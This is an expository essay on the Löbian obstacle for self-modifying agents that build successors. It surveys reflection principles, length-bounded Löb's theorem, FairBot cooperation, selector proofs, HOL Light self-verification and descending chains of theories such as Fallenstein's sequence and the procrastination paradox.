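A reader defended the narrowest restriction in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. The reader argued that "if there is a proof of a contradiction, then a contradiction holds" does not make a system inconsistent, because one can use it to derive a contradiction only after finding a proof of one. The reader withdrew the argument after noticing that this was the case of Löb's theorem for a contradiction. A theory can safely include the sentence when it refers to a different, consistent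 theory, but when it refers to the theory that contains it, that theory is inconsistent, because Löb's theorem provides the proof of a contradiction.

### What a different parent gains

If the successor uses T, the parent can use a stronger theory U, which consists of T plus reflection sentences about T. The box in these added axioms means provability in T, not in U. If T is sound, the axioms are true, so U is sound too. Here, restricting the class does reduce what the parent has to assume. For example, the parent needs only Con(T) for the vault, but it needs a Σ1 reflection sentence about T for the lever.

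The parent can often restrict its trust without losing any conclusions it cares about. Suppose it wants to prove γ, and could do so with the help of one reflection sentence about an unrelated sentence φ, such as a claim about prime numbers. T then proves (□φ → φ) → γ, where □ refers to T, and the parent can reason as follows:

1. If T does not prove φ, then □φ → φ is true, and γ follows. So T proves "□φ or γ".
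2. If φ is true, then □φ → φ is true again, and γ follows. So T proves φ → γ, and by the first two conditions on □ it also proves □φ → □γ.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give "□γ or γ".
4. With the reflection sentence □γ → γ, the parent can conclude γ.

The parent can therefore replace its trust in T about prime numbers with trust in T about γ. Kogure and Kurahashi extend this argument to proofs that use any finite number of reflection sentences. The extended argument involves sentences such as "□φ or γ", so the class must contain these too, at least up to equivalence in T. This gives a simple proof of a theorem by the logician Lev Beklemishev, which covers the classes Σₙ for n ≥ 1 and Πₙ for n ≥ 2. If the full local schema proves a sentence in one of these classes, the schema restricted to that class also proves it.

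Π1 is missing from this list because "□φ or γ" is generally not Π1 even when γ is Π1. A parent that trusts only Π1 sentences can therefore be unable to reach some conclusions, even about vaults. Suppose a program searches for a T-proof of "T is inconsistent" and opens the vault if it finds one. "The vault is never opened" is then equivalent to Con(T + Con(T)). A parent with only the Π1 schema has the axioms T + Con(T), so by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that the vault is never opened unless T proves its own inconsistency. A parent with the Σ1 schema can prove it, because the reflection sentence for not-Con(T), together with Con(T), implies that T does not prove not-Con(T). The parent can repeat this step to prove that T + Con(T + Con(T)) is consistent, and so on for any finite number of steps.

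For goals that need uniform reflection, the parent can assume less by limiting the class of formulas in the same way. Replacing the axiom with a rule of inference, without limiting the formulas, would not weaken the assumption. Suppose the rule lets the parent infer "for every x, φ(x)" whenever it has proved "for every x, T proves φ(x)". *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) reports that adding this rule for all formulas φ, with further variables allowed, is equivalent to adding full uniform reflection for T.

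Restricting reflection to certain sentences has the clearest effect when the successor uses a weak theory. Cordón–Franco and colleagues state that if elementary arithmetic (EA) is extended with uniform reflection about EA for Σₙ₊₁ sentences, it proves exactly the same theorems as IΣₙ, which has induction axioms for Σₙ formulas. So a parent that uses IΣ₁ can trust an EA-based successor's proofs of Σ2 goals, such as "from some day on, the machine never breaks down". For Σ3 goals, IΣ₂ is enough. In each case the parent can justify its trust by induction, without a special axiom about the successor's proofs.

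None of this lets the parent build a successor that uses U, because Löb's theorem also applies to U, whichever sentences its axioms cover.

The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes another way around the problem. An agent that reasons in a logic L could accept other agents' proofs in L if it held a separate belief, outside L, that conclusions proved in L will turn out to be true. A reply to the post objects that L together with this belief is just a new system, L′, which trusts L but not itself. The objection also applies if the separate belief covers only goal sentences. When the agent uses that belief to decide what to do, it is reasoning in L′. A successor with the same design would also reason in L′, so the agent's belief about L does not justify building it.

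## Limits that avoid the collapse: shorter proofs, weaker axioms, a stronger parent

In the reflection sentence □φ → φ, the box covers T-proofs of every length. If the parent trusts only proofs up to a fixed length, the collapse does not occur. Let □ₙφ mean that φ has a T-proof of at most n symbols. For every sentence φ and every particular n, T proves

□ₙφ → φ

without any added axiom. As with a single code number, T proves this by a bounded check, here of the finitely many strings of up to n symbols.

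A parent can therefore build a successor that uses the parent's own axioms, provided the successor ignores proofs longer than, say, a million symbols.

However, checking every string is a poor way to get this guarantee. Even with an alphabet of ten symbols, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings to check, and the parent would be doing all the successor's reasoning in advance. The limit is useful only if T has a shorter proof of the guarantee.

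### What the guarantee costs

Let Con_T(n) be the sentence "no T-proof of 0 = 1 has n symbols or fewer". Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether the length of the shortest T-proof of this sentence is at most polynomial in n, and showed that it is at least n^ε for some ε greater than 0. Pavel Pudlák proved that a polynomial is enough for a wide class of theories that includes PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. His survey *Incompleteness in the finite domain* gives sharper bounds for finitely axiomatised theories that can code finite sequences. If the proof system for such a theory has a rule for naming an object that is known to exist, the length lies between constant multiples of n/(log n)² and n.

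The short proofs work because a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. T can define truth for sentences up to any given level of complexity and use that definition to prove that the axioms are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is false. The argument covers all the short proofs together, so the parent does not learn which one the successor will find.

Con_T(n) by itself doesn't give the parent □ₙφ → φ, even for the vault. If the vault opens at step 10¹⁰⁰, T may need far more than n symbols to prove that it is open then. A short false proof that the vault is never opened might therefore lead to no contradiction within n symbols. The parent can get around this by applying Pudlák's bound to T + not-φ:

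1. T + not-φ has a proof of polynomial length that its axioms lead to no contradiction within n + c symbols, where c is a small allowance that depends on φ.
2. T therefore proves "if not φ, there is no such contradiction".
3. A T-proof of φ with at most n symbols would give such a contradiction, because T + not-φ has not-φ as an axiom.
4. T therefore proves "if not φ, then not □ₙφ", which is □ₙφ → φ turned round.

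(If T + not-φ is inconsistent, T proves φ, and the implication follows at once.)

The length of the parent's proof grows polynomially with the successor's proof-length limit. If the parent also has a limit, it can build only successors whose guarantees it can prove within that limit. The known bounds don't settle whether the successor's limit can be as high as the parent's.

The cost also depends on which theory has to be proved consistent.

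| Parent's axioms | Successor's axioms | Length of the parent's proof that the successor's axioms give no contradiction within n symbols |
|---|---|---|
| T | T | at least n^ε, at most polynomial in n |
| T + Con(T) | T | about log n, the space needed to write n |
| T | T + Con(T) | exponential by direct checking; Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial is enough |

A proof of the conjecture in the last row would imply that P ≠ NP. Some stronger theories do not require such long proofs. Pavel Hrubeš found true Π1 sentences that T cannot prove but that can be added to T while the required proofs stay polynomial in length.

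*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what such bounds mean for a sceptic who finds only statements about feasible sizes meaningful. If she accepts only a weak system, and conjectures like Pudlák's are right, any proof she accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. She may then reasonably keep looking for longer contradictions.

### When the limit is a variable

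T proves □ₙφ → φ for each specific n, but the single sentence "for every n, □ₙφ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem applies to it. One might try to avoid the theorem by letting the goal change with the limit. For example, a successor limited to proofs of at most k characters might have to keep the vault closed only for the first k steps.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that this does not work. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be a computable function that sets the limit. Suppose T proves

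for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

If f grows fast enough, there is a number K such that T proves

for every k > K, p(k)

Critch defines "fast enough" using a function E that bounds the length of proofs about proofs. If φ has a proof of at most m characters, then T can prove that φ has such a proof using at most E(m) characters. The limit f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c × log k), for every constant c. The logarithm is there because a proof about k must contain the digits of k. Critch expects E to be roughly linear in a well-designed proof system, and f(k) = (log k)² would then be enough. If k has a thousand binary digits, this limit is about a million characters.

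The proof follows the ten lines of Löb's theorem while keeping count of characters. It uses a formula ψ(k) that T proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows more slowly than f but faster than log k. For all large enough k:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. T can prove this fact in at most E(g(k)) characters.
2. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of p(k) that has fewer than f(k) characters.
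3. By the assumption about T, p(k) is then true. Lines 1 to 3 therefore establish ψ(k).
4. This argument is one proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds a number of characters proportional to log k, so ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
5. By lines 1 to 3, p(k) follows.

In the vault example, T would prove that the vault stays closed for k steps, for every large k and however the vault works. If the vault opens at step 500, T is inconsistent. A parent can therefore approve a successor whose limit it has written down, but it has no general theorem covering any limit a successor might choose later. If the parent can set a maximum in advance, it needs only the instance for that maximum.

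Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other for every large k, although each seems to wait for the other until the search runs out. Critch put the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. To prove the result, let p(k) be "the two copies cooperate". If there is a short enough proof of p(k), both programs find it and cooperate. T can prove this from their code, so p(k) holds for every large k by the bounded theorem.

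*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes this as a solution that "leans into Löb", and offers logics meant to avoid the obstacle as a complement to it. A proof that the programs cooperate causes them to cooperate, but a proof that the vault stays closed has no effect on the vault, so FairBot doesn't show how to trust a successor with it.

### Parts of Peano arithmetic

The parent can allow proofs of any length if it restricts the axioms they use. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, but each proof uses only finitely many of them. Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of every part of itself that has finitely many axioms. PA also proves uniform reflection for each such part.

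This is again because truth is definable up to any fixed level of complexity. PA can prove that any proof can be rewritten so that its formulas are not much more complex than the axioms and the conclusion, and then that each line of the rewritten proof is true. A parent that uses PA can therefore approve a successor with induction only for Σ₅ formulas, for any goal and proofs of any length.

PA cannot prove the single sentence "every finite part of PA is consistent". Every PA-proof lies within some finite part, so that sentence would imply Con(PA). The parent therefore has to choose a particular finite part before it builds, just as it had to choose the length limit.

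### Proving consistency one derivation at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that a proof for each case, with a guarantee that the method never fails, already counts as a proof of consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, works with what he calls selector proofs. A selector proof of a series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has two parts: a program s, and a PA-proof of

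for every x, s(x) codes a PA-proof of F(x)

Let F(x) be "x does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1". Given a derivation d, Artemov's program finds a bound on the complexity of the formulas in d. It then writes a PA-proof of F(d) by showing that every line of d is true at that level of complexity and that 0 = 1 is not. PA proves that the program succeeds for every d, but it does not prove "for every x, F(x)", which is Con(PA).

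Artemov holds that the series, not Con(PA), expresses what David Hilbert meant by consistency. Hilbert's claim was about finite derivations, while the variable in Con(PA) also ranges over the infinite elements of non-standard models. On this view, Gödel's theorem shows only that PA cannot prove a needlessly strong formula. Artemov concludes that logic does not prevent theorem provers and artificial intelligence from verifying themselves.

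Artemov acknowledges the objection that a trivial program passes the same formal test. Given x, the program checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the program writes out the check as a proof of F(x). If it does, the program derives F(x) from the contradiction. The program also works for an inconsistent theory, so the formal result alone is no reason to trust PA. Artemov excludes it by requiring the selector to come from a genuine informal proof. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement, to exclude consistency statements like Rosser's.

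In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák says that a consistency proof would be useless in a theory whose consistency we did not already believe. Artemov answers such objections by saying that the informal proof convinces us, and that formalising it in PA shows that it uses no assumption stronger than those of PA. That reasonably describes what the formalisation achieves, but our conviction then rests on the informal argument that the axioms of PA are true, which was already the usual reason for trusting PA.

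In practice, the parent needs to know what it can infer about a proof it has not seen. Once the successor's derivation d is available, the parent can run the program to get a proof that d is not a proof of 0 = 1, but it could just as well follow the lines of d itself. Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) explains why an explicit program helps. If PA proves that F(n) has a proof, one can conclude that PA proves F(n) only if PA is 1-consistent. With a program s, one can instead compute s(n) and check it, but this also requires a particular n.

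Before the search begins, the parent has only a variable, not a specific number. Suppose it has a selector proof that, for every x, the vault is closed at step x. It can conclude that the vault is never opened if it has Con(PA), but Con(PA) is the axiom it was trying to do without.

By the same reasoning, PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. If it did, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov credits this limit to Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) uses the same argument for length-limited consistency statements. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) calls the limit firm but finds selector proofs useful as a technical tool, for instance in proving one theory consistent relative to another.

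A lemma of Gadsby's shows that the selector proofs that add something new are those where PA cannot confine all the proofs s(x) to one finite part of PA. When it can, PA can use reflection for that part and prove "for every x, F(x)" in the ordinary way. Goodstein sequences give a selector proof that is new, because the proof that the sequence from m ends needs more induction as m grows.

### Theories without full multiplication

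Dan Willard found theories that can prove their own consistency in one line, because each has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from its axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent. Willard's theories remain consistent because they are weak in two respects.

These weaker theories prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two numbers have a product, though they can verify particular products such as 2 × 6 = 12. Gödel's argument requires the theory to prove that whenever a proof exists, a further proof about that proof also exists. Roughly, the numbers that encode these proofs grow too fast for a theory without full multiplication to prove that they all exist.

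The consistency axiom also uses a restricted notion of proof, the semantic tableau. To prove a claim this way, one assumes that it is false and breaks this assumption into simpler parts until every branch contains a contradiction. The method has no rule for proving a lemma and then using it.

Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that the tableau versions collapse if the base theory also proves that every two numbers have a product. For one such base theory, Willard can restore self-verification by using Herbrand-style proofs, which can be exponentially longer than tableaux. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) lists, among earlier results, a version of Gödel's second theorem for theories with addition alone, so dropping multiplication does not remove every obstacle.

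A parent gains little from this kind of consistency. It showed that the vault stays closed by combining the successor's proof with a refutation, using both as lemmas. An axiom that excludes only tableau proofs of a contradiction does not directly exclude the combined proof. As with Rosser's consistency statement, the parent can assert the axiom but can't use it as it needs to.

### A parent with more axioms

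The parent can keep full arithmetic and ordinary proofs if its axioms are stronger than the successor's. The table compares two parents, assuming that T is sound and that each parent can prove everything else it needs about the successor's design and the world.

| Successor and goal | Parent with T + Con(T) | Parent with T + uniform reflection for T |
|---|---|---|
| T, "the vault is never opened" | may build | may build |
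| T, "every request is eventually answered" | may not build in general | may build |
| T + Con(T), either goal | may not build in general | may build |
| the parent's own axioms, either goal | may not build in general | may not build in general |

To see why the third row holds, suppose T + Con(T) proves φ. Then T proves Con(T) → φ. The parent can derive this implication by reflection for T, and it can prove Con(T), so it can conclude φ. By the same argument, a parent with uniform reflection can trust a successor that has T and any finite number of the parent's reflection axioms, but it cannot trust one that has all of them.

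Designers could give a parent reflection for its successor's theory, reflection for the resulting theory, and so on for several generations. A reviewer suggested this to MIRI as an easy way out of the obstacle. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that such finite approaches help "in a sense" but leave the underlying problem unsolved. MIRI was studying why the best models of abstract reasoning fail when they refer to themselves, and was not planning to run arithmetical agents for which someone only had to pick a large enough number.

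### Does accepting T commit one to trusting T?

T does not prove the added axioms, so someone has to justify giving them to the parent. Solomon Feferman held that a person who accepts T is implicitly committed to reflection for T. The reflection sentences only state, in the language of T, what follows from taking T's theorems to be true.

The philosopher Walter Dean objected in 2015 that someone can have coherent reasons for accepting a theory that do not extend to its reflection principles. A finitist may accept primitive recursive arithmetic because it captures exactly the reasoning that finitism allows. The theory's reflection principles go beyond that reasoning, so a finitist who committed to them would have to give up finitism.

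Adding uniform reflection for all formulas to elementary arithmetic (EA) gives all the induction axioms of PA. So if accepting a theory commits someone to uniform reflection for that theory, anyone who accepts EA is already committed to PA.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* gives a more recent defence that derives the commitment from two principles, invariance and reflection. In outline, invariance says that commitments carry over between theories when a weak base theory can verify that one contains the other. Reflection says that if the base theory can verify that T yields φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, then anyone who accepts T is committed to "for every x, φ(x)". Uniform reflection follows by the argument already given for Feferman's equivalent schema.

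The derivation is valid, but a critic such as Dean can reject the second principle, which allows the step from the verified instances to the general statement. Artemov stops before this step, but the parent needs it.

A designer who accepts T because they think its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth has the same reason to accept reflection for T. A designer who accepts T only because it seems consistent doesn't have that reason, since a consistent theory can prove false statements, as PA + not-Con(PA) does. Either way, the designer has to add reflection to the parent's axioms explicitly.

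### A theorem prover that verifies its own logic

HOL Light is a working proof checker for higher-order logic (HOL), which can express statements about functions, sets of functions and so on. Every theorem it accepts must pass through a kernel of about 400 lines of code. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel. Since Gödel's theorem ruled out a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent, he proved two nearby results:

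- HOL with an additional axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Harrison strengthened the parent in the first result and weakened the successor in the second. In both cases, he gave each type in the logic a set of possible values and showed that the rules of inference lead only to statements true in this interpretation. This is a soundness proof, and consistency follows because some statement is false in the interpretation.

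The two results differ in how many sets the interpretation needs. Without the axiom of infinity, the basic type of individuals can have a single member. Every type built from it is then finite, so one infinite set can hold them all. With the axiom, there are as many individuals as natural numbers, and the logic also has types for the sets of individuals, the sets of those sets, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that any one set is large enough to hold all these types. Axiom I asserts that such a set exists. The set is larger than the set of natural numbers, and for any size κ smaller than its own, 2^κ is smaller too. Harrison notes that standard set theory proves there is such a set, so the axiom is not exotic.

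The second result is useful even though people use HOL with the axiom of infinity. Almost all the implementation bugs found in HOL systems had come from renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without that axiom. A proof about the logic without it would therefore have exposed most of the errors that worried Harrison.

He also considered whether a bug in HOL Light might have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. He thought it unlikely that a bug never noticed elsewhere would affect this particular proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but a different internal design.

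The verification did not cover the rules for defining new constants and types, and its model of the code simplified some features of the programming language. Harrison knew of one weakness that the model left out. Text strings in that language could be changed after they were created, so the kernel's data was not fully protected. Kumar and colleagues later proved that HOL, including its rules of definition, is sound, and produced a verified implementation of its rules of inference.

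Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built on this formalisation to implement a reflection principle for HOL within HOL. They were partly motivated by self-modifying programs, but one reviewer noted that they did not try the principle on any. The reviewer also saw no sign of a program inside HOL that could check the proofs a successor would produce. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed further development.

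## How long a chain of successors each kind of trust allows

A parent that has reflection for its successor's theory can build that successor, but the successor then needs a theory it can trust for its own successor. Designers can provide for several generations in advance. Let P₀ be PA, and let each Pₙ₊₁ be Pₙ + Con(Pₙ). If the goal is to keep the vault closed, an agent that reasons in P₁₀₀ can build one that reasons in P₉₉, and so on down to PA. An agent that reasons in PA can still build successors that reason in finite parts of PA, each with less induction than the one before, but this sequence also ends.

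The chain is still finite if the first agent starts at a higher level. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh 2021) describes how Alan Turing continued such series past all the finite levels. The theory P_ω combines all the Pₙ, and P_ω₊₁ adds Con(P_ω). An agent with P_ω₊₁ can build one with P_ω, which can build one with Pₙ for any n. The first agent's theory therefore sets no limit on the length of the chain, but once its successor chooses n, only finitely many levels remain. A chain from any higher level also ends, because the levels are ordinals and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

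An endless chain needs a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ... that descends forever. The sequence can't return to an earlier theory, for the same reason that two agents can't vouch for each other. The theories mathematicians actually work with, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, don't seem to contain such a sequence. Walsh calls this a well-known empirical phenomenon. It hasn't been proved, because nobody has precisely defined which theories count as "natural". All known endless descents use self-reference or similar devices.

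### Trusting the next theory to be consistent

Haim Gaifman once asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of this kind. Łełyk and Walsh record the answer, which Harvey Friedman, Smorynski and Solovay found independently. There is a computable sequence of sound theories, all containing PA, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. But there is no such sequence, even of merely consistent theories, for which PA proves the single sentence

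for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)

The sequence that Fallenstein and Christiano found is short enough to write down. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Then

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁))

For any particular n, PA can prove ψ(n) by a bounded check, provided that ZFC is consistent. So each Tₙ does prove Con(Tₙ₊₁).

The definition looks circular, because T₀ refers to T₁, T₁ refers to T₂, and there is no last theory to start from. A program that lists the axioms can avoid this problem by using its own code number. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that such a definition also has only one solution, up to equivalence. Suppose PA proves that two solutions agree. Every theory in either solution contains PA, so it proves this too, and it can replace references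 to one solution with references to the other. The corresponding theories then have equivalent axioms, so the solutions do agree. By Löb's theorem, PA proves outright that they agree.

Uniqueness also shows why the condition ψ(n) is necessary. Without it, each Tₙ would be PA + Con(Tₙ₊₁). A sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies this definition, because adding to PA the false statement that an inconsistent theory is consistent makes it inconsistent. By uniqueness, this is the only solution. With the condition in place, PA can't prove that a sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies the definition. To do so, it would have to prove the single statement that ψ(n) is provable for every n, which together with Con(PA) would imply Con(ZFC).

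Fallenstein's proof that T₀ is consistent starts inside ZFC:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1.
2. PA can check this proof, so it refutes ψ(n). The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing, and Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
3. For smaller numbers ψ holds. So Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T₀.
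4. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. It therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is the same as "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
5. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this, since it is a Σ1 fact. By line 4, ZFC would then prove its own consistency, and so it would be inconsistent.

If ZFC is consistent, then so is T₀. T₀ proves the Π1 sentence Con(T₁), and a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence, so T₁ is consistent. By the same argument, T₂ is consistent, and so on for every Tₙ. Every Tₙ is therefore sound, because its only axiom beyond those of PA has a true conclusion.

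Fallenstein notes that the condition can use T₀ itself in place of ZFC, so the strength of ZFC is not essential. With this change, if T₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories Pₙ, so T₀ is consistent if all the Pₙ are.

### What an agent can do with this sequence

Since trusting consistency is enough for Π1 goals, an agent that reasons in T₀ can build a successor that reasons in T₁ and keeps the vault closed. That successor can build another that reasons in T₂, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

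Each theory is slightly weaker than the one before. The extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a true Π1 sentence, and Tₙ can prove it because Tₙ proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. An agent with T₀ can approve a successor with T₁, but it can't approve a plan to use T₀ for every generation, even though T₀ proves everything the later theories prove.

The loss of strength is mild. Each theory adds a true Π1 sentence to PA, and such axioms add no provably total functions, so every agent in the chain can justify the same waiting times as an agent reasoning in PA. Fallenstein measures strength by proof-theoretic ordinals, which rank theories roughly by how much induction they support. These ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some generation onwards all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured, but had not checked, that all the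 theories have PA's ordinal from the start.

The second half of the theorem limits what PA can prove about the whole chain. Fallenstein mentions that a Löbian argument establishes this for the sequence above. The argument can go as follows for any sequence in which PA proves that every theory contains PA. Suppose PA proves that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), and let φ be "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Suppose □_PA φ.
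2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves φ, and therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Each Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so each Tₙ is inconsistent, which is φ.

PA has now proved □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ. T₀ contains PA, so it proves that T₁ is inconsistent, and it also proves that T₁ is consistent. T₀ is therefore inconsistent.

This does not stop any agent from building a successor. An agent with T₀ needs only the proof of Con(T₁), and its successor can find the proof of Con(T₂) before building the next agent. But designers who accept only PA have no proof that every generation will find the proof it needs.

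### Trusting the next theory to be sound

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had earlier described a sequence with much stronger trust, in which each theory proves full uniform reflection for the next. Visser (1988) had already studied such sequences in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*. He contrasts them with ascending hierarchies, which grow as one keeps reflecting on what one has accepted, and says that descending ones "rest on presumption".

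Łełyk and Walsh give a version of Visser's sequence with a weak base theory. With PA as the base, and in Fallenstein's form, it is

Uₙ = PA + (no number up to n codes a ZF-proof of 0 = 1 → uniform reflection for Uₙ₊₁)

where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. These theories are consistent if ZF is, by the same argument as before. If ZF were inconsistent, the chain would have a last useful member, and ZF can prove that a finite ladder of reflection principles above PA is consistent.

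But the theories are not sound. Let χ be the Σ1 sentence "ZF is inconsistent". Löb's theorem shows that all of them prove χ:

1. Suppose PA proves "for every n, Uₙ proves χ".
2. Each Uₙ contains PA, so Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves χ.
3. Uₙ can now consider two cases. If some number up to n codes a ZF-proof of 0 = 1, then χ is true. If not, Uₙ has reflection for Uₙ₊₁, and since Uₙ₊₁ proves χ, χ is again true.
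4. So every Uₙ proves χ.

This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if PA proves "every Uₙ proves χ", then every Uₙ proves χ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every Uₙ proves χ, and this is true because PA is sound. So U₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

If ZF is consistent, then χ is a false Σ1 sentence and none of the theories is even 1-consistent. The third line fails for Fallenstein's sequence because trusting the next theory to be consistent justifies accepting only its Π1 theorems, and χ is Σ1.

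A different choice of condition would not make full reflection safe. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about every infinite series of theories that extend PA and each prove the next one sound. All these theories have only non-standard models, so the natural numbers themselves do not satisfy their axioms. (Arithmetic must be able to define the series, a condition that any series listed by a program meets.)

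### The lever that every agent leaves to the next

The title of Yudkowsky's note refers to what such agents would do with an open-ended task. Suppose the goal is for the lever to be pressed at some time, and a new agent takes charge at each step. The agent at step t reasons in Uₜ. It would rather not press the lever itself, so it first looks for a proof, up to a generous length limit that grows with t, that the lever will be pressed at some later step. If it finds one, it hands over to the next agent. Otherwise it presses the lever.

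The agent at step t can argue:

1. The next agent will either press the lever or find a proof in Uₜ₊₁ that the lever will be pressed later.
2. If it presses the lever, the lever is pressed after step t.
3. If it finds a proof, then by reflection for Uₜ₊₁ the lever will be pressed later, and so after step t.
4. Either way, the lever will be pressed after step t.

The agent therefore leaves the lever alone. The agent at each step finds a version of this short argument, so none of them ever presses the lever.

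The proofs are valid and the axioms are consistent, but each agent has proved a false Σ1 sentence. If any agent pressed the lever, all the earlier agents would be right, but there is no last agent who has to press it. If the chain had a known final step, the agent at that step would have no successor to rely on and would have to press the lever.

Agents with Fallenstein's theories avoid this problem because line 3 concerns a Σ1 sentence and they trust only consistency. For the same reason, they can't delegate a goal like the lever to a successor.

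### An endless chain for 1-consistency

To trust a proof about the lever, the agents need only 1-consistency, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than full soundness. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) constructs a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent, so this kind of trust can also continue forever.

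Each theory is EA plus one sentence φₙ, which states that IΣ₂ proves some false Σ1 sentence by a proof with code number p, and that 1-consistency over EA can be iterated p − n times. IΣ₂ proves no false Σ1 sentence, so φₙ is false. It is still useful because in a non-standard model where φₙ holds, p is an infinite element, so subtracting 1 for each generation never reaches 0.

These theories are 1-consistent but unsound. Łełyk and Walsh generalise Visser's method to higher grades of trust, and for 1-consistency their method gives theories that are sound as well. Let S be a sound theory which proves that PA stays 1-consistent however many times one adds a statement of 1-consistency. In Fallenstein's form, the sequence is roughly

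Vₙ = PA + (no number up to n codes an S-proof of a false Σ1 sentence → Vₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent)

For any particular n, PA can prove the condition by a proof that lists the Σ1 sentences with S-proofs up to n and checks a witness for each. These witnesses exist because S is sound. The proof that V₀ is 1-consistent resembles Fallenstein's, with 1-consistency in place of consistency throughout. The other theories are then 1-consistent too, and they are sound because the axioms they add to PA are true.

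If the agents with the lever use these theories, one of them will press it. An agent delays only if its theory proves that the lever will be pressed later, and a 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ1 sentence. So the agent at step 0 either presses the lever or is right that a later agent will.

Each Vₜ does prove that Vₜ₊₁ is 1-consistent, which seems to be all that the four-line argument needs, but the proofs the agents need can be too long for them to find. To use its trust in Vₜ₊₁, the agent at step t must first prove the condition on t, and for this it may have to find witnesses for Σ1 sentences that S proves. The function R from the earlier discussion of waiting times, here taken for the theory S, bounds those witnesses and eventually exceeds every non-decreasing function that S proves total. So if the agents' search limit is a simple function such as 2ᵗ plus a billion symbols, some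 agent will fail to find the proof that it can rely on its successor and will press the lever.

Agents in this chain also lose more strength from one generation to the next than agents in Fallenstein's chain. Since Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent, it also proves that the function R for Vₙ₊₁ is total, which Vₙ₊₁ itself cannot prove. Each agent can therefore approve some servers with longer waiting times than its successor can. Every theory in the chain still contains PA, so every agent can approve any waiting time that PA can justify.

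### No endless chain for 2-consistency

For the next level up, however, Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, each extending EA and proving that the next is 2-consistent.

Let D be the sentence "some program lists such a sequence". The idea of the proof is to show that EA + D proves its own consistency. Reasoning in EA + D, take a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on of the kind that D describes:

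1. Remove T₀. In what remains, each theory still proves that the next is 2-consistent. Let F be the sentence that states this about the shortened sequence.
2. F has the form "for every n there is a proof", so it is a true Π2 sentence.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it stays consistent when we add F.
4. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together with F, this means that the shortened sequence is also of the kind that D describes.
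5. T₀ + F therefore proves D. Since T₀ + F is consistent and contains EA, EA + D is consistent.

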